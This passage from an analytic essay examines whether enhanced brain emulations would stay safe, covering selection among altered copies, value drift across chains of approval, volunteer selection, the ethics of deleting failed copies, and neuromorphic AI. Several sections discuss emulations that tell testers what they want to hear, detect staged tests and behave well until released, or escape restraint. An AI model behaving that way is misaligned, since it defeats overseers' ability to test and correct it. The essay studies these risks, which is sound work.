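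Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work in an emulation economy. He estimates the saving at a factor of two or three. But deleting a spur also deletes everything she learned.

Starting each copy of an emulation from a state saved on a good morning raises output once, but education could keep raising it. Shulman imagines thousands or millions of copies of one student, each taught in a different way. The teachers test all the copies and use the best one as the starting point for the next round. Human schools can't run such a controlled experiment because no two pupils start out identical. Some of the resulting teaching methods might work only for that student, while others might also help unrelated emulations.

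This requires good tests and a supply of minds that don't object to deletion, but not a theory of how the brain works. A million rested, superbly trained emulations might outdo any human institution at a task like redesigning a national power grid. However, copies of Ana share her blind spots. Hanson expects work teams to mix people who think in different ways, which would help, but these teams still couldn't solve a problem that needs an idea beyond any human.

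### Testing small changes and keeping the best

Better thinking probably requires changing the brain itself, and the brain is badly organised for this. Salamon compared it to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that nobody can safely alter one part of it. But evolution improved brains by trying variations, without understanding them, and Salamon argued that the makers of emulations could do the same.

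A team could make many copies of Ana and change something small in each, such as how strongly one class of synapse responds to a chemical signal. Shulman proposes changes that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic differences. The team then gives every copy the same tests, keeps the one that does best, deletes the others and starts again from the winner. It doesn't need to know why a change works, but it needs a fair idea of which settings to alter and by how much, or nearly every copy will fail.

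Shulman expects most alterations to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill. A team can still find improvements by trial and error if a few changes help and it is willing to delete the failures. If emulations are conscious, each failure is a damaged person, so the team would have to be willing to damage and delete a great many people.

### An illustration with 1,000 variants

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each change shifts Ana's ability at random, and the shifts follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. About two thirds of the variants then land within 3 points of the original. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the middle, so the best variant gains an average of 3.24 × 3, or about 9.7 points.

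The table shows how the gain depends on the number of variants, using the earlier central estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation.

| Variants run at once | Average gain of the best | H100-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 points | 200,000 |
| 100 | 7.5 points | 2 million |
| 1,000 | 9.7 points | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11.6 points | 200 million |

Running 1,000 variants at once would occupy about half of the world's estimated stock of AI chips at the end of 2026. Testing ten times as many variants in a round adds only two or three points, so several small rounds are better than one large one. Ten rounds of 100 variants involve the same 1,000 tests but use a tenth of the chips. If the gains from each round add up, the ten rounds would yield 75 points, but they would take ten times as long as a single round.

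IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so a gain of 9.7 points would lift an average person above about three quarters of the population. That is useful but far from superintelligence. Ten rounds of 1,000 variants would add 97 points. If the bell curve held that far, fewer than one person in 20 billion would reach that level naturally, and no existing test could measure it.

These totals depend on generous assumptions. If the average change does harm, as Shulman expects, the gain shrinks quickly. With an average loss of 5 points, the best of 1,000 variants gains only 4.7 points, and with an average loss of 10, even the best variant is slightly worse than the original Ana.

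The example also assumes that the team can measure ability perfectly. If the test scores contain random errors, the top scorer's result will be partly due to luck. Her real gain averages 6.9 points if the errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, and 2.8 points if they have a standard deviation of 10.

Adding up the gains from each round also assumes that each new change helps an altered brain as much as it would have helped the original, and that useful changes don't run out. In a highly interconnected system, two changes that each help on their own may cancel out or do harm together. These assumptions are the least certain part of the example, and the difference between 10 points and 97 depends on them.

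### Why each round takes months

An afternoon of puzzle tests would miss most of what the team needs to know about a modified emulation. A superhuman engineer or scientist has to learn new fields, finish long projects and stay sane throughout. There is no known quicker way to check this than to give the emulation difficult work and wait. Sotala adds that some modifications may cause problems that appear only in the long run, so the testers would have to follow each copy for an extended period.

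If each round takes six subjective months, ten rounds take five calendar years at human speed, one year at five times human speed and less than two days at 1,000 times. Each round starts from the winner of the last, so the rounds can't run in parallel, and extra hardware can shorten the search only by making the emulations run faster.

Long tests would help by giving unmodified emulations running at the same speed months to watch what was happening. The improved copies could also spend those months studying themselves, and might learn to choose promising changes instead of trying them at random.

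### Hanson's "limited set of tweaks"

Hanson's scenario depends on this kind of search not going very far. *The Age of Em* assumes that brains are too complex and too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise an emulation usefully, beyond a "limited set of tweaks". Hanson imagines 1,000 useful tweaks by the time emulation wages fall close to hardware costs, but assumes that even together they would leave emulations recognisably human. Otherwise, ordinary economics and psychology could not predict how emulations would live.

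Being able to emulate a brain accurately doesn't imply understanding it well enough to improve it. An emulation is built from a scan of the brain and rules for how single neurons behave, and someone could have both without knowing how intelligent thought arises from the whole.

Brains may also tolerate change better than Hanson supposes. Some children who lose an entire hemisphere to surgery still grow up able to walk, talk and study. This suggests that many slightly altered emulations would remain sane, so the search for improvements would take fewer resources and be less cruel. It doesn't suggest that many of the alterations would be improvements.

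Evolution has tested variations for a very long time, so any simple change that made people cleverer without drawbacks has probably spread already. But some changes would have had drawbacks that don't apply to emulations. A larger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, and neither would matter to an emulated Ana. Hanson's assumption is therefore more plausible for random adjustments to brain chemistry than for changes in brain size.

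### Enlarging the brain or adding to it

Extra hardware that can't make Ana faster might still enlarge her mind. Sotala suggests that it could give a mind something like a larger working memory, so that it could follow more trains of thought and weigh more considerations in one decision. Brain size seems to correlate with intelligence in rats, in people and across species. But the correlation in people is modest, and an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's, so size alone is not enough.

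The difficulty is wiring the new parts, because a scan records how Ana's own neurons connect but not how a million extra ones should. The new neurons would have to form their connections through learning. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) suggests they could, arguing that most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses variations of one basic procedure and can process almost any kind of signal. When surgeons redirected visual signals in young animals to the area that normally handles sound, that area developed visual representations. Mice born with a gene for an extra light-sensitive pigment learned to distinguish colours that ordinary mice can't.

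Most of this flexibility disappears with age. An adult who loses the cortex that handles colour does not regain colour vision, though a young child probably would. New cortex added to Ana's brain would therefore have to start in something like a child's state, and her makers would have to know how young cortex differs from old. Sotala and Valpola suggest continually adding new areas so that some part of the mind is always ready to specialise.

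Designing a new brain region for a particular purpose would be more ambitious. Sotala describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would perceive computer code much as the visual cortex perceives objects. Just as people see a blue cup as blue under yellow or red light, someone with a codic cortex would see at a glance that two differently written programs do the same thing. A similar region for structures might let Ana see the weak point of a bridge as directly as she now sees its colour.

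Of the changes so far, this comes closest to quality superintelligence, since it would give Ana a kind of perception that no human has. It also demands the most knowledge, because the designers would need to know what the new region should compute, what form its signals should take and how the rest of the brain would use them. By the time they knew all this, they might also know enough to build a mind without starting from Ana's.

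### Joining two minds

Sotala and Valpola mainly discuss "coalescence", the merging of two or more minds through connections like those inside a single brain. The brain's two halves communicate through the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. When surgeons cut it, the patient can end up with what Sotala and Valpola regard as two conscious minds, each with its own knowledge and attention. They reason that connecting two brains would do the reverse and produce one mind with access to what both had known.

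The number of connections would probably have to be at least in the millions. They consider three ways of making them:

- Surgeons could connect two living brains directly.
- Each person could grow used to an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain, and people could then link these devices together.
- Both people could become emulations first.

Emulation removes the physical problem. If Ana and a geologist named Tomas run on the same computer, a connection between one of her neurons and one of his may be essentially the same as one between two of her own.

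The new mind would still need time to form, because a connection between two regions is useless until each has learned what the other's signals predict. Sotala and Valpola compare joining a brain to an exocortex with learning a skill or recovering from a brain injury. They expect the process to take at least days, and more likely months or years. An emulation would experience a year in about ten weeks at five times human speed, or in about nine hours at 1,000 times.

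Joining two minds would help by revealing connections that neither could have noticed alone. Tomas may know something about clay that would change how Ana designs foundations, without realizing that it matters to her. Conversation helps only if one of them thinks to raise the subject, but a joined mind could connect the two pieces of knowledge without looking for a link. This goes beyond ordinary teamwork, though a mind made from two people might still fall far short of superintelligence.

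Directly merging two minds would probably leave a single focus of attention, so the merged mind might know more but do fewer things at once than the two could separately. Sotala and Valpola think an exocortex could support several streams of thought that share one memory. Such a system would combine features of a collective and a quality superintelligence.

Joining two copies of the same person should be easiest, since their brains match almost neuron for neuron, but it would be nearly pointless if they knew the same things. The most promising pair might be two copies of Ana who separated years earlier, one to study engineering and the other geology.

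Sotala and Valpola list many ways that merging minds could go wrong. The merged mind might not be sane. Two people who thought they shared a goal might discover after merging that they didn't. Members would lose their privacy, and an enemy could create a deliberately flawed mind and send it to join a rival group. Sotala and Valpola also acknowledge skipping many technical details. Their confidence that neuroscientists already understand the cortex fairly well still looks premature, since models of a fruit fly's brain still need correcting against experiments on living flies.

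### Whether each gain would lead to the next

A superintelligence that began as Ana would probably need many improvements, each making the next easier to find. This assumes what Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation can make a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence more than doubles in eight generations.

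The thesis might be false. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to a limit of about 21% above the starting point. There might also be a ceiling on intelligence, or more intelligent minds might not be better designers.

Emulations seem quite likely to see diminishing gains as long as the team relies on small changes to an existing brain. The team would make the easiest improvements first, and each later change would have to work with all the earlier ones. The outlook would be better if smarter emulations came to understand the brain well enough to redesign it, because they would no longer depend on lucky variants. Chalmers thinks emulation would soon lead to an extendible method, whether by modifying emulated brains, by learning from them how thinking works, or by putting large groups of fast emulations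 to work on AI. Only modifying emulated brains would clearly count as self-enhancement.

### Would success remove the reason to build de novo AI?

Suppose self-enhancement works, and some of Ana's descendants become superintelligent. People who wanted superhuman work done could hire them. The enhanced emulations would have a selfish reason not to build de novo AI, since a new kind of mind might displace them. They should also be better than anyone before them at judging how dangerous such an AI would be. The world would then go through its second transition without anyone building a superintelligence from scratch.

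The abilities emulations gained by enhancing themselves would also make them better at building an AI. An emulation somewhat cleverer than any human might decide that designing an AI is easier than continuing to alter itself, or less likely to change what it cares about. Sotala offers another reason to switch, which is that designers can make an AI easy to understand and modify from the beginning. Chalmers expects something similar of enhanced biological brains. He thinks they would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because living tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may impose limits. An emulation could run faster than living tissue but still be limited by that architecture.

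People might also enhance themselves to keep up with AI that already exists or is on its way. Chalmers writes in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that a person who wants to match the speed and capacity of non-biological systems has to leave the biological brain behind, either by replacing it part by part or by scanning it and enhancing the resulting upload.

The order in which the methods become available favours de novo AI. Speed, copying and better organisation need no new knowledge of the brain, so they would come first, and they would speed up every kind of research. An emulation civilization would therefore have far more capacity to design AI before it had any emulation of superhuman quality. Self-enhancement might still produce superintelligence first. The earlier estimate for finishing general AI after a moratorium was 27 to 55 subjective years, while the ten rounds of selection in the example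 take five. But the example assumes that the gains add up perfectly. If Hanson is right that only limited tweaks are possible, AI researchers would reach superintelligence first.

Much also depends on how far ahead the first enhanced emulations are. A group that became superintelligent well before anyone else might be able to stop others from building a rival. If a dozen competing firms each had slightly enhanced staff, all of them would be better equipped to build de novo AI, and one firm's decision not to build it would have little effect on the rest.

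## Would an enhanced emulation still have human values?

An enhanced emulation could be as dangerous as any de novo superintelligence if it stopped caring about people. The main reason to expect it to be safer is that it would start with the values of the person it was copied from. Its developers would only need to avoid damaging those values while making it more capable, whereas the developers of a de novo AI have to define values such as kindness and work out how to teach them to a system that starts with none.

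For this to work, the scan has to capture Ana's values, those values have to be good, and every enhancement has to preserve them. Preserving her values still allows some change. People's values change as they learn, and Ana might welcome a change that made her more patient.

The contrast with de novo AI is weaker than it used to be. According to the 2026 memo behind the earlier hardware estimates, language models already contain a rich model of human values because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. But a system can know what people value without caring about it, just as a swindler can. A faithful emulation of Ana would care about the things she cares about.

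Four things could still go wrong. A change that makes Ana cleverer might also alter her motives. The people who volunteer for scanning might have worse values than most people. Great power and isolation might corrupt a mind that was sound at the start. Competition might slowly remove the traits that people value most, even if nobody intends it.

### Cleverer, but with different motives

Small chemical changes already affect personality, and the memo lists several examples. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, alter how people process emotions. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. A difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects thinking style. Making someone much more intelligent is a far larger intervention, so according to the memo it would probably disturb personality too.

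This evidence concerns mood, memory and style of thinking more than values. Someone who starts taking an antidepressant usually still loves the same people and keeps the same promises. But doctors prescribe these drugs because their side effects are tolerable, and a team that altered Ana's synapses at random would have no assurance that the side effects would be.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 22*, another post from Katja Grace's reading group, argues that brains are robust only against problems that animals encounter, such as ageing or internal bleeding. Brains did not evolve to withstand someone who could adjust any part of them at will. The earlier evidence that children can lose a hemisphere and still grow up able to study is therefore only partly reassuring, because the remaining tissue in those children still works by its normal rules.

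If an enhancement did change Ana's motives, her makers might try to change them back with the digital equivalent of drugs. *Superintelligence 22* doubts that such drugs could be precise enough. A drug might make her calmer or more trusting, but it is hard to imagine one that corrects a slightly wrong idea of human happiness. Anyone who could design such a drug would probably understand values well enough to specify them for an AI.

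Modified minds would also be harder to predict than ordinary ones, one of the doubts Bostrom raises in *Superintelligence 27*. According to the memo, the effects of changes would probably also be harder to interpret in an emulated brain than in a synthetic system whose architecture the developers control.

AI's advantage here depends on how people build it. A large neural network's abilities form during training, much as Ana's formed during her life, and in both cases a team can read every number in the computer without knowing what most of them mean. Developers are still freer to rebuild the network, even without understanding it, because Ana's makers have to keep her brain largely as it is or lose the reason for starting with her.

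### Selecting for ability moves other traits

The search described earlier, in which a team tests 1,000 altered copies of Ana and keeps the cleverest, could change her motives even if no single alteration did much harm. Suppose each alteration also shifts her concern for strangers. If these shifts are unrelated to ability, picking the cleverest copy selects a shift at random. Over ten rounds the random shifts partly cancel, and Ana's concern typically ends up about √10, or 3.2, standard deviations above or below where it began, where one standard deviation is the typical size of a shift in a single round.

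The result is worse if the cleverest copies tend to be slightly less concerned. If the correlation between ability and concern is −0.2, a winner who leads by 3.24 standard deviations in ability loses, on average, 0.65 standard deviations of concern per round (0.2 × 3.24). These losses all go in the same direction, so they add up to 6.5 standard deviations after ten rounds.

The correlation is invented, but a link of this kind is plausible. A copy who never stops to ask what the work is for will finish more of it. A copy who cares above all about passing the test will too, and she may learn to tell the testers whatever they want to hear.

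### Checking each step

A careful team would test values as well as ability, make small changes, and pause for a long time between them to look for drift. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) suggests a "safety pact", in which an emulation copies itself before making any modifications. The copy has the authority to reverse the changes within a set period if it judges that they have made the original worse.

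Saved copies also let the team test Ana repeatedly, starting her from the same moment in thousands of different situations. In one she might be offered a bribe, and in another she might have a chance to hide a fatal mistake. If she passes all *n* independent trials, the team can be 95% confident that her failure rate in such situations is below about 3/*n*, which is 0.1% for 3,000 trials.

However, the team can learn from the trials only about situations that resemble them. The most important situation is one in which Ana has real power over everyone else, and the team can only stage that. If Ana is cleverer than her testers, she might notice the staging and behave well until they release her.

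Approval at every step also doesn't guarantee a good final result. Suppose the original, Ana 0, is followed by improved successors Ana 1, Ana 2 and so on, and each keeps 99% of what the one before it cared about. Ana 0 examines Ana 1, finds her almost perfect and approves. Ana 1 approves Ana 2 for the same reason. Nobody in the chain sees a change large enough to reject, but Ana 50 has only 61% of the original values left. The table shows the result for other rates of loss.

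| Values lost at each step | Left after 10 steps | Left after 50 steps | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

The table shows why a chain of approvals can't replace a comparison with the starting point. It is a simplification, though, because values don't really come in countable units and the table leaves out the possibility that lost values return.

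Dividing an enhancement into smaller steps may reduce how far an emulation's values drift, depending on how the drift adds up. If drift is proportional to the size of the step and always goes in one direction, the total is the same however many steps there are. If it goes in random directions, the errors partly cancel, and 100 small steps produce only about a tenth of the drift of one large step. But every test misses changes below a certain size, and if a fixed amount of drift goes undetected at each step, taking more steps increases the total. The best step size therefore depends on how accurately the team can measure values, which nobody has yet tried to do in an emulation.

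A better safeguard is to have Ana 0 judge every generation. A team can restart her from a saved copy whenever it needs her, so her standards don't drift. But she understands less and less of what she is judging. If Ana 50 wants to tear down every bridge in the country, she may have lost her mind, or she may have noticed a danger that Ana 0 can't understand. She may also be persuasive enough to win approval either way. Ana 49 would understand the argument better, but she shares nearly all of Ana 50's drift. The team could ask every generation from 0 to 49 and stop if any objects, but this would also block changes that Ana 0 would have accepted if she had understood them.

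Checking might improve along with the minds, which would limit the drift. If the first step loses 1% of Ana's values, the next 0.5%, the next 0.25% and so on, the total loss never exceeds 2%. At some point Ana could improve herself with almost no further drift, but she would then be protecting the values she had at that point. If she had already lost 30% of her original values, she would have little reason to want them back, and she would be very good at preserving her current ones.

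These safeguards take time, and a rival who skips the pauses will get ahead. The safeguards therefore work best if one organisation has a monopoly on emulation or if regulators can hold everyone to the same pace. A monopoly reduces the risk of accidents caused by haste, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the character of whoever runs it and on whose brain they choose to scan.

### Who would volunteer?

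Because scanning destroys the brain, the first emulations are likely to be copies of people who were willing to die, or at least to take a very large risk. If they experiment on copies of themselves, they must also be willing to create many damaged minds and delete them. A cautious or tender-hearted person might refuse at either stage, but caution and tender-heartedness are the qualities people would most want in a future superintelligence.

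There is a little evidence on what kind of person finds uploading acceptable. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) gave 1,007 English-speaking adults a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots, which replace his neurons one by one and copy his brain's activity to a computer. His body falls limp, and he wakes up inside the machine. Participants with more Machiavellian personalities (more calculating, manipulative and self-interested) tended to approve of him slightly more, with a correlation of 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Approval correlated more strongly (0.26) with a willingness to harm one person to save several others.

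The study measured approval of someone else's decision, not willingness to make that decision oneself. The finding about Machiavellianism was also exploratory. The researchers had preregistered a prediction about psychopathy, but that link disappeared when they made a small change to their statistical model.

Even taken at face value, the effect would be modest. Suppose the same correlation held for willingness to upload, and only the keenest 1% of people volunteered. If both traits followed a bell curve, the average volunteer would be about half a standard deviation more Machiavellian than the public, or more so than about two people in three. Other traits could matter too. *Would You Exchange Your Soul for Immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) found less approval of mind uploading among people who felt that their lives mattered or who believed in an afterlife.

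The more serious worry is an unusual volunteer, since one person could become the template for millions of copies. Althaus and Baumann warn in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that malevolent people with access to emulation could threaten humanity's survival or cause suffering on a vast scale. They favour screening candidates for malevolent traits, using tests that a manipulative person can't fake. Such tests don't yet exist, and Machiavellian candidates are the most likely to beat an ordinary questionnaire.

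A project could avoid asking anyone to die by scanning the preserved brains of people who had already died of natural causes. These people would still be unusual, because few choose to have their brains preserved. Screening would also be more limited if the first human emulation combines data from many brains, as Schons expects, because its makers could screen the donors but couldn't interview the person they were about to create.

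### Power, speed and isolation

A faithful emulation of a good person could still turn out badly. Bostrom's doubt about human nature applies even if a project chose someone of exceptional virtue, because it would be hard to predict how she would behave with superhuman intelligence and a real opportunity to take over the world.

Ana's record as an honest engineer is evidence of how she behaves among equals, when colleagues can check her work and courts can punish her. No human has ever been entirely free of such limits. Althaus and Baumann note that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits contributed to some of history's worst catastrophes. Those dictators needed other people to carry out their orders, and all of them eventually died, whereas Ana could staff a government with copies of herself and would not grow old.

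Speed would make her lonely as well. At 1,000 times human speed, a ten-second pause in a conversation with a living friend lasts nearly three hours for Ana, and the friend's one-week holiday lasts 19 years. Her makers could give her company by running several emulations at the same speed. People lived in small bands for most of their history, so a small community might be enough to keep her sane. But it might not keep her values close to those of people outside, because a closed group can develop strange ideas. At five times human speed, the ten-second pause lasts less than a minute, and loneliness is much less of a problem.

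More intelligence might help Ana resist these pressures. She could foresee how power would affect her judgement, as a recovering alcoholic foresees the effects of a drink, and arrange for others to restrain her. But she would have to want restraint and accept it before she became strong enough to escape it.

Hanson thinks people worry too much about values. In a post that *Superintelligence 22* quotes, he compares living among robots to choosing a country to move to. Most people would look for a place with useful trading partners and little crime, and would not study surveys of its inhabitants' values. He argues that shared law matters most, even once robots are vastly more capable than people. If the robots rely on the same law to keep the peace among themselves, they have a reason to respect human property too.

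This argument works best when many enhanced emulations have roughly equal power and need the law to protect them from one another. It works less well when one emulation, or one group of loyal copies, is far ahead of everyone else and doesn't need that protection. Human safety would then depend on what that emulation or group cared about.

### Traits that don't pay

A balance of power leaves equal rivals competing with each other. Bostrom describes how emulations might then lose what makes them valuable through a series of sensible business decisions. They could replace their own arithmetic with a rented module copied from a better mathematician, then rent a language module, and finally rent one that looks at their goals and makes their decisions for them. Each change makes them more productive, so emulations who prefer to do their own thinking gradually lose ground. In the extreme case, a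 rich and technologically advanced society has no conscious beings left to enjoy the wealth.

In Bostrom's other scenario, emulations remain conscious but give up friendship, art, games and everything else that takes time away from work. Nobody has to force them, because those who work all the time can afford to make more copies of themselves.

Even a small difference in productivity could have this effect quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that workers who never rest double their wealth every month, as in Hanson's fast-growing economy, while those who keep some leisure take 1.1 months. The leisured workers' wealth then halves relative to the tireless workers' every 11 months. If the leisured start with 99% of the wealth, they have half after about six years and 1% after about twelve. They might be richer than ever in absolute terms, but Bostrom would still count this as a disaster, because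 almost all future resources would go to beings whose lives contain little of value.

Some enjoyable activities might survive because they impress others, though Bostrom doubts it. A peacock's tail is useless except as proof that its owner is healthy enough to carry it, and human wit and music may have spread for similar reasons. But emulations don't need to attract mates to reproduce, and an auditor who can inspect a mind directly gives better proof of its abilities than a song does.

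Accurate copying won't solve the problem either. It prevents random errors, but Ana can still change by learning or by adding new parts to her mind. The original population would also include some people who were happy to give up all leisure. Bostrom concludes that society would have to change economic incentives, for example by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidising the kinds of minds people value. Any country that did this alone would fall behind its competitors, so he thinks it requires a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top.

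Bostrom doesn't claim that any of this will happen. It depends heavily on whether minds can be split into parts that work just as well when combined with parts of other minds. If a language module works properly only with the reasoning module that grew up beside it, whole minds may remain the most efficient unit. Hanson views the brain as a tightly integrated system, which would make this outcome more likely. *Superintelligence 18*, on Bostrom's 2014 version of the argument, also raises the question of whether happiness helps people work harder. If it does, competition would tend to preserve it.

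### Between success and extinction

Discussions of de novo superintelligence often focus on two outcomes. Either its developers give it the right goals and the future goes extremely well, or they fail and it pursues something unrelated to human welfare, such as maximizing paperclips, and everyone dies. An enhanced emulation starts with human values and may lose only some of them, which allows many more outcomes between these two.

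Ana might keep her love of fine structures but lose interest in the people who use them. She might care about everyone she knew before the scan and regard the rest of humanity as a nuisance. She might want people to be happy but no longer see why they should make their own decisions, and so keep them safe and content under permanent supervision. Many people would prefer any of these futures to extinction, but all fall far short of what the original Ana would have wanted.

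Some outcomes could be worse than extinction. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would not hurt people for the sake of hurting them, but humans are capable of spite, revenge and cruelty. If enhancement weakened Ana's sympathy but left her resentments intact, she might want her enemies to stay alive and suffer. This risk is probably smaller than the risk of mild corruption, but anyone looking for the safest route has to count it separately, because an estimate of the chance of extinction doesn't include it.

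Partial corruption of an emulation's values is also harder to notice than total corruption. Testers would probably be alarmed at once by an emulation that had lost all human feeling, but they could miss that it cared about much less than it used to if it still joked, kept its promises and remembered its mother's birthday.

### The failed copies

If emulations are conscious, the safeguards against value drift could do them great harm. Suppose a team ran ten rounds of tests, each on 1,000 variants for six subjective months, and kept one variant from each round. It would reject and delete 9,990 copies. Together, those copies would live through almost 5,000 subjective years, and many of the copies would be confused or mentally ill. Testing a mind in 3,000 moral dilemmas would add thousands more short lives.

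*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) examines this conflict through a fictional emulation called Emma. A company builds her in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She needs the equivalent of several million years of brain activity to get from incoherence to something like a dream or psychosis, and about another million to become coherent. To test whether she is safe, the company lets her believe that she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory and adjusts her brain whenever it dislikes her choice. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals stay the same. Before her full release, her copies go through about ten billion subjective years of testing.

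Bradley and Saad identify ten ways the company probably wrongs Emma. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her and makes others suffer. It deceives her, manipulates her beliefs, watches her thoughts, exploits her labour and confines her. It also stunts her abilities and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. Several of these wrongs are also standard safety measures. For example, testers who want to know how Emma would behave when free have to make her believe she is free.

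The company could defend itself in several ways, and Bradley and Saad find each defence inadequate:

- **Self-defence.** The confused early versions of Emma threaten nobody. The later ones are dangerous only because the company chose to create them.
- **Keeping backups.** Saving Emma's earlier states may avoid destroying her, but it creates more minds for which the company is responsible, and somebody has to decide what finally becomes of them.
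- **Making up for the harm.** A happy later life doesn't cancel a serious wrong, and pleasure given to one copy does nothing for another copy that the company has already deleted.
- **Consent.** Emma can't agree in advance to the process that makes her capable of agreeing. Her consent would also need to be informed, while the tests depend on keeping her ignorant.

The objection about consent is weaker for an emulation of a particular person. Ana exists before the scan, so she can read a description of the experiments and agree to them. She can even agree to later deception, much as patients in a drug trial agree not to be told whether they are taking the drug. But a copy in severe distress may want to withdraw that consent, and an altered copy may no longer be the person who gave it. If the team lets copies leave the experiment, it will lose information about the most harmful changes, but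 if it doesn't, the original Ana has in effect signed away the freedom of thousands of other people.

Bradley and Saad argue for delaying such minds until their makers can meet these objections, but they don't say that ethical testing is impossible. Meanwhile, a team could use kinder methods, such as starting with changes that resemble natural human variation, stopping a trial at the first sign of distress, and storing failed copies in the hope of repairing them later. At the earlier central estimate of two petabytes each, 9,990 copies would take about 20 exabytes. Storing them would be expensive but wouldn't require any processors to run them.

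Kinder methods would also produce less information. A team that stops every painful trial early and never deceives Ana won't learn how she behaves under prolonged suffering or when she thinks nobody is watching. It would have to enhance her more slowly or accept more uncertainty about what she had become. A team with fewer scruples could move faster, and its emulations would come from people who had read the same description of the experiments and didn't mind them.

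## Would brain-derived AI take the place of AI built from scratch?

Brain research could lead to a third kind of superintelligence, besides enhanced people and machines built from scratch. A team that learned how the brain does something useful could build that method into a computer program and leave out the rest of the person.

If researchers learn to copy parts of the brain's design while they are still trying to emulate a whole brain, neuromorphic AI might arrive first, in which case an emulation civilization would never form. If this happens after they succeed, emulations would be studying their own brains, and later software might borrow so much from those brains that nobody would need to design a mind from scratch.

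### From a copied person to a machine

The table starts with an exact copy of Ana, the bridge engineer, and ends with a system that contains nothing copied from a brain.

| System | What it takes from a brain | Does it have human motives? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful emulation | Everything that matters in one person's brain | Yes, that person's |
| Edited emulation | One person's brain, with changes | At first, but less certainly after each change |
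| Partial emulation | One region or function | Only if it includes the circuits behind human drives |
| Neuromorphic AI | Principles or selected parts | Only if its designers find those circuits and copy them |
| De novo AI | Nothing copied | It has whatever motives its design or training produces |

These categories have no sharp boundaries. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on AI and emulation, describes grades of fidelity from a copy of one person to a mind that is human-like in some tasks and alien otherwise. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a forum post, argues that emulations, once improved enough, stop being emulations and become neuromorphic. Nobody has defined how much improvement that takes. Even for faithful emulations, scientists do not agree on what counts as "good enough", a researcher named Brown told MIT's McGovern Institute.

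Ana could become a different person long before she lost her human motives. If a fault in the scan erased her memories of her family and her training, she might no longer be the same person, but she might still dislike pain, enjoy company and feel sorry for someone who was hurt. An edit might instead remove her sympathy and leave every memory in place. She could then answer any question about her childhood and still be dangerous. Whether anyone should trust a system therefore depends more on which parts of the brain it copies than on how much of the brain it copies.

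### The learning algorithm and the drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains produce motives, distinguishes between the part of the brain that learns and the part that sets the goals for that learning. He thinks the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm. The experiments described earlier, in which an area that normally handles sound learned to process vision, fit this view.

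Byrnes's "Steering Subsystem" contains the core of human innate drives. He describes it as a tangled web with no uniform design, made up of a few thousand small groups of neurons that each have their own job, such as tracking loneliness. Some of these groups are in the hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain.

A simplified example shows how the two parts might work together. Ana, aged four, shares her lunch with another child, who smiles at her. Circuits she was born with respond to the smile and send a signal that makes the moment pleasant. Her cortex learns that sharing tends to lead to such moments, so she becomes more likely to plan for them. After thousands of similar episodes, she has an idea of kindness and cares about it. If the inborn circuits had responded to something else, the same algorithm would have learned to pursue that just as skilfully.

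An engineer who copied only the algorithm would have to supply a substitute for the drives. Suppose the engineer rewarded the system for each bridge design that clients approved. The system might learn engineering as well as Ana did. It would probably also learn a lot about clients' feelings, because that helps to win approvals, but it would have no reason to care about them. The engineer would have to specify good values from scratch, just as the developers of de novo AI do.

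In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) compares de novo AI, neuromorphic AI and emulation, and warns that neuromorphic AI would lack built-in safeguards such as compassion. According to 80,000 Hours' *Whole Brain Emulation*, Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI less safe than other kinds of AI. Byrnes is more hopeful about a system with the right drives, reasoning that if people can be good and make the future better, a sufficiently human-like AI can too.

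Researchers will probably work out the learning algorithm first, though. If the cortex works in much the same way throughout, a team that understands one patch understands most of it, but there is no such shortcut for the drives. Byrnes estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten of the neuron groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take three centuries.

Copying Ana's adult cortex is different from copying the algorithm alone, because her cortex already contains what she has learned about kindness. Without her drives, she might keep behaving well out of habit for a while. But nothing would steer her later learning in a human direction, and a superintelligence has a lot left to learn. No one knows how long the habits would last, and the division between cortex and drives is itself a theory about a brain that researchers still understand poorly.

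### Why partial results would probably come first

Bostrom expects emulation technology to produce a distorted, only roughly human mind before it produces a faithful copy of a person. Even before that, he thinks, the research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI. *Superintelligence 27* gives this as one reason against promoting emulation, along with the danger of a second transition. Bradley and Saad also think neuromorphic systems and coarse-grained emulations might arrive before a detailed emulation.

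Researchers reached a similar view at a two-day workshop that the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held after its 2011 conference. In their report, they judged that neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before whole brain emulation. They advised against speeding up emulation technology, according to *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion that quotes the report. The deciding reason was that faster work on emulation would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, which they expected to lower the chance of a good outcome.

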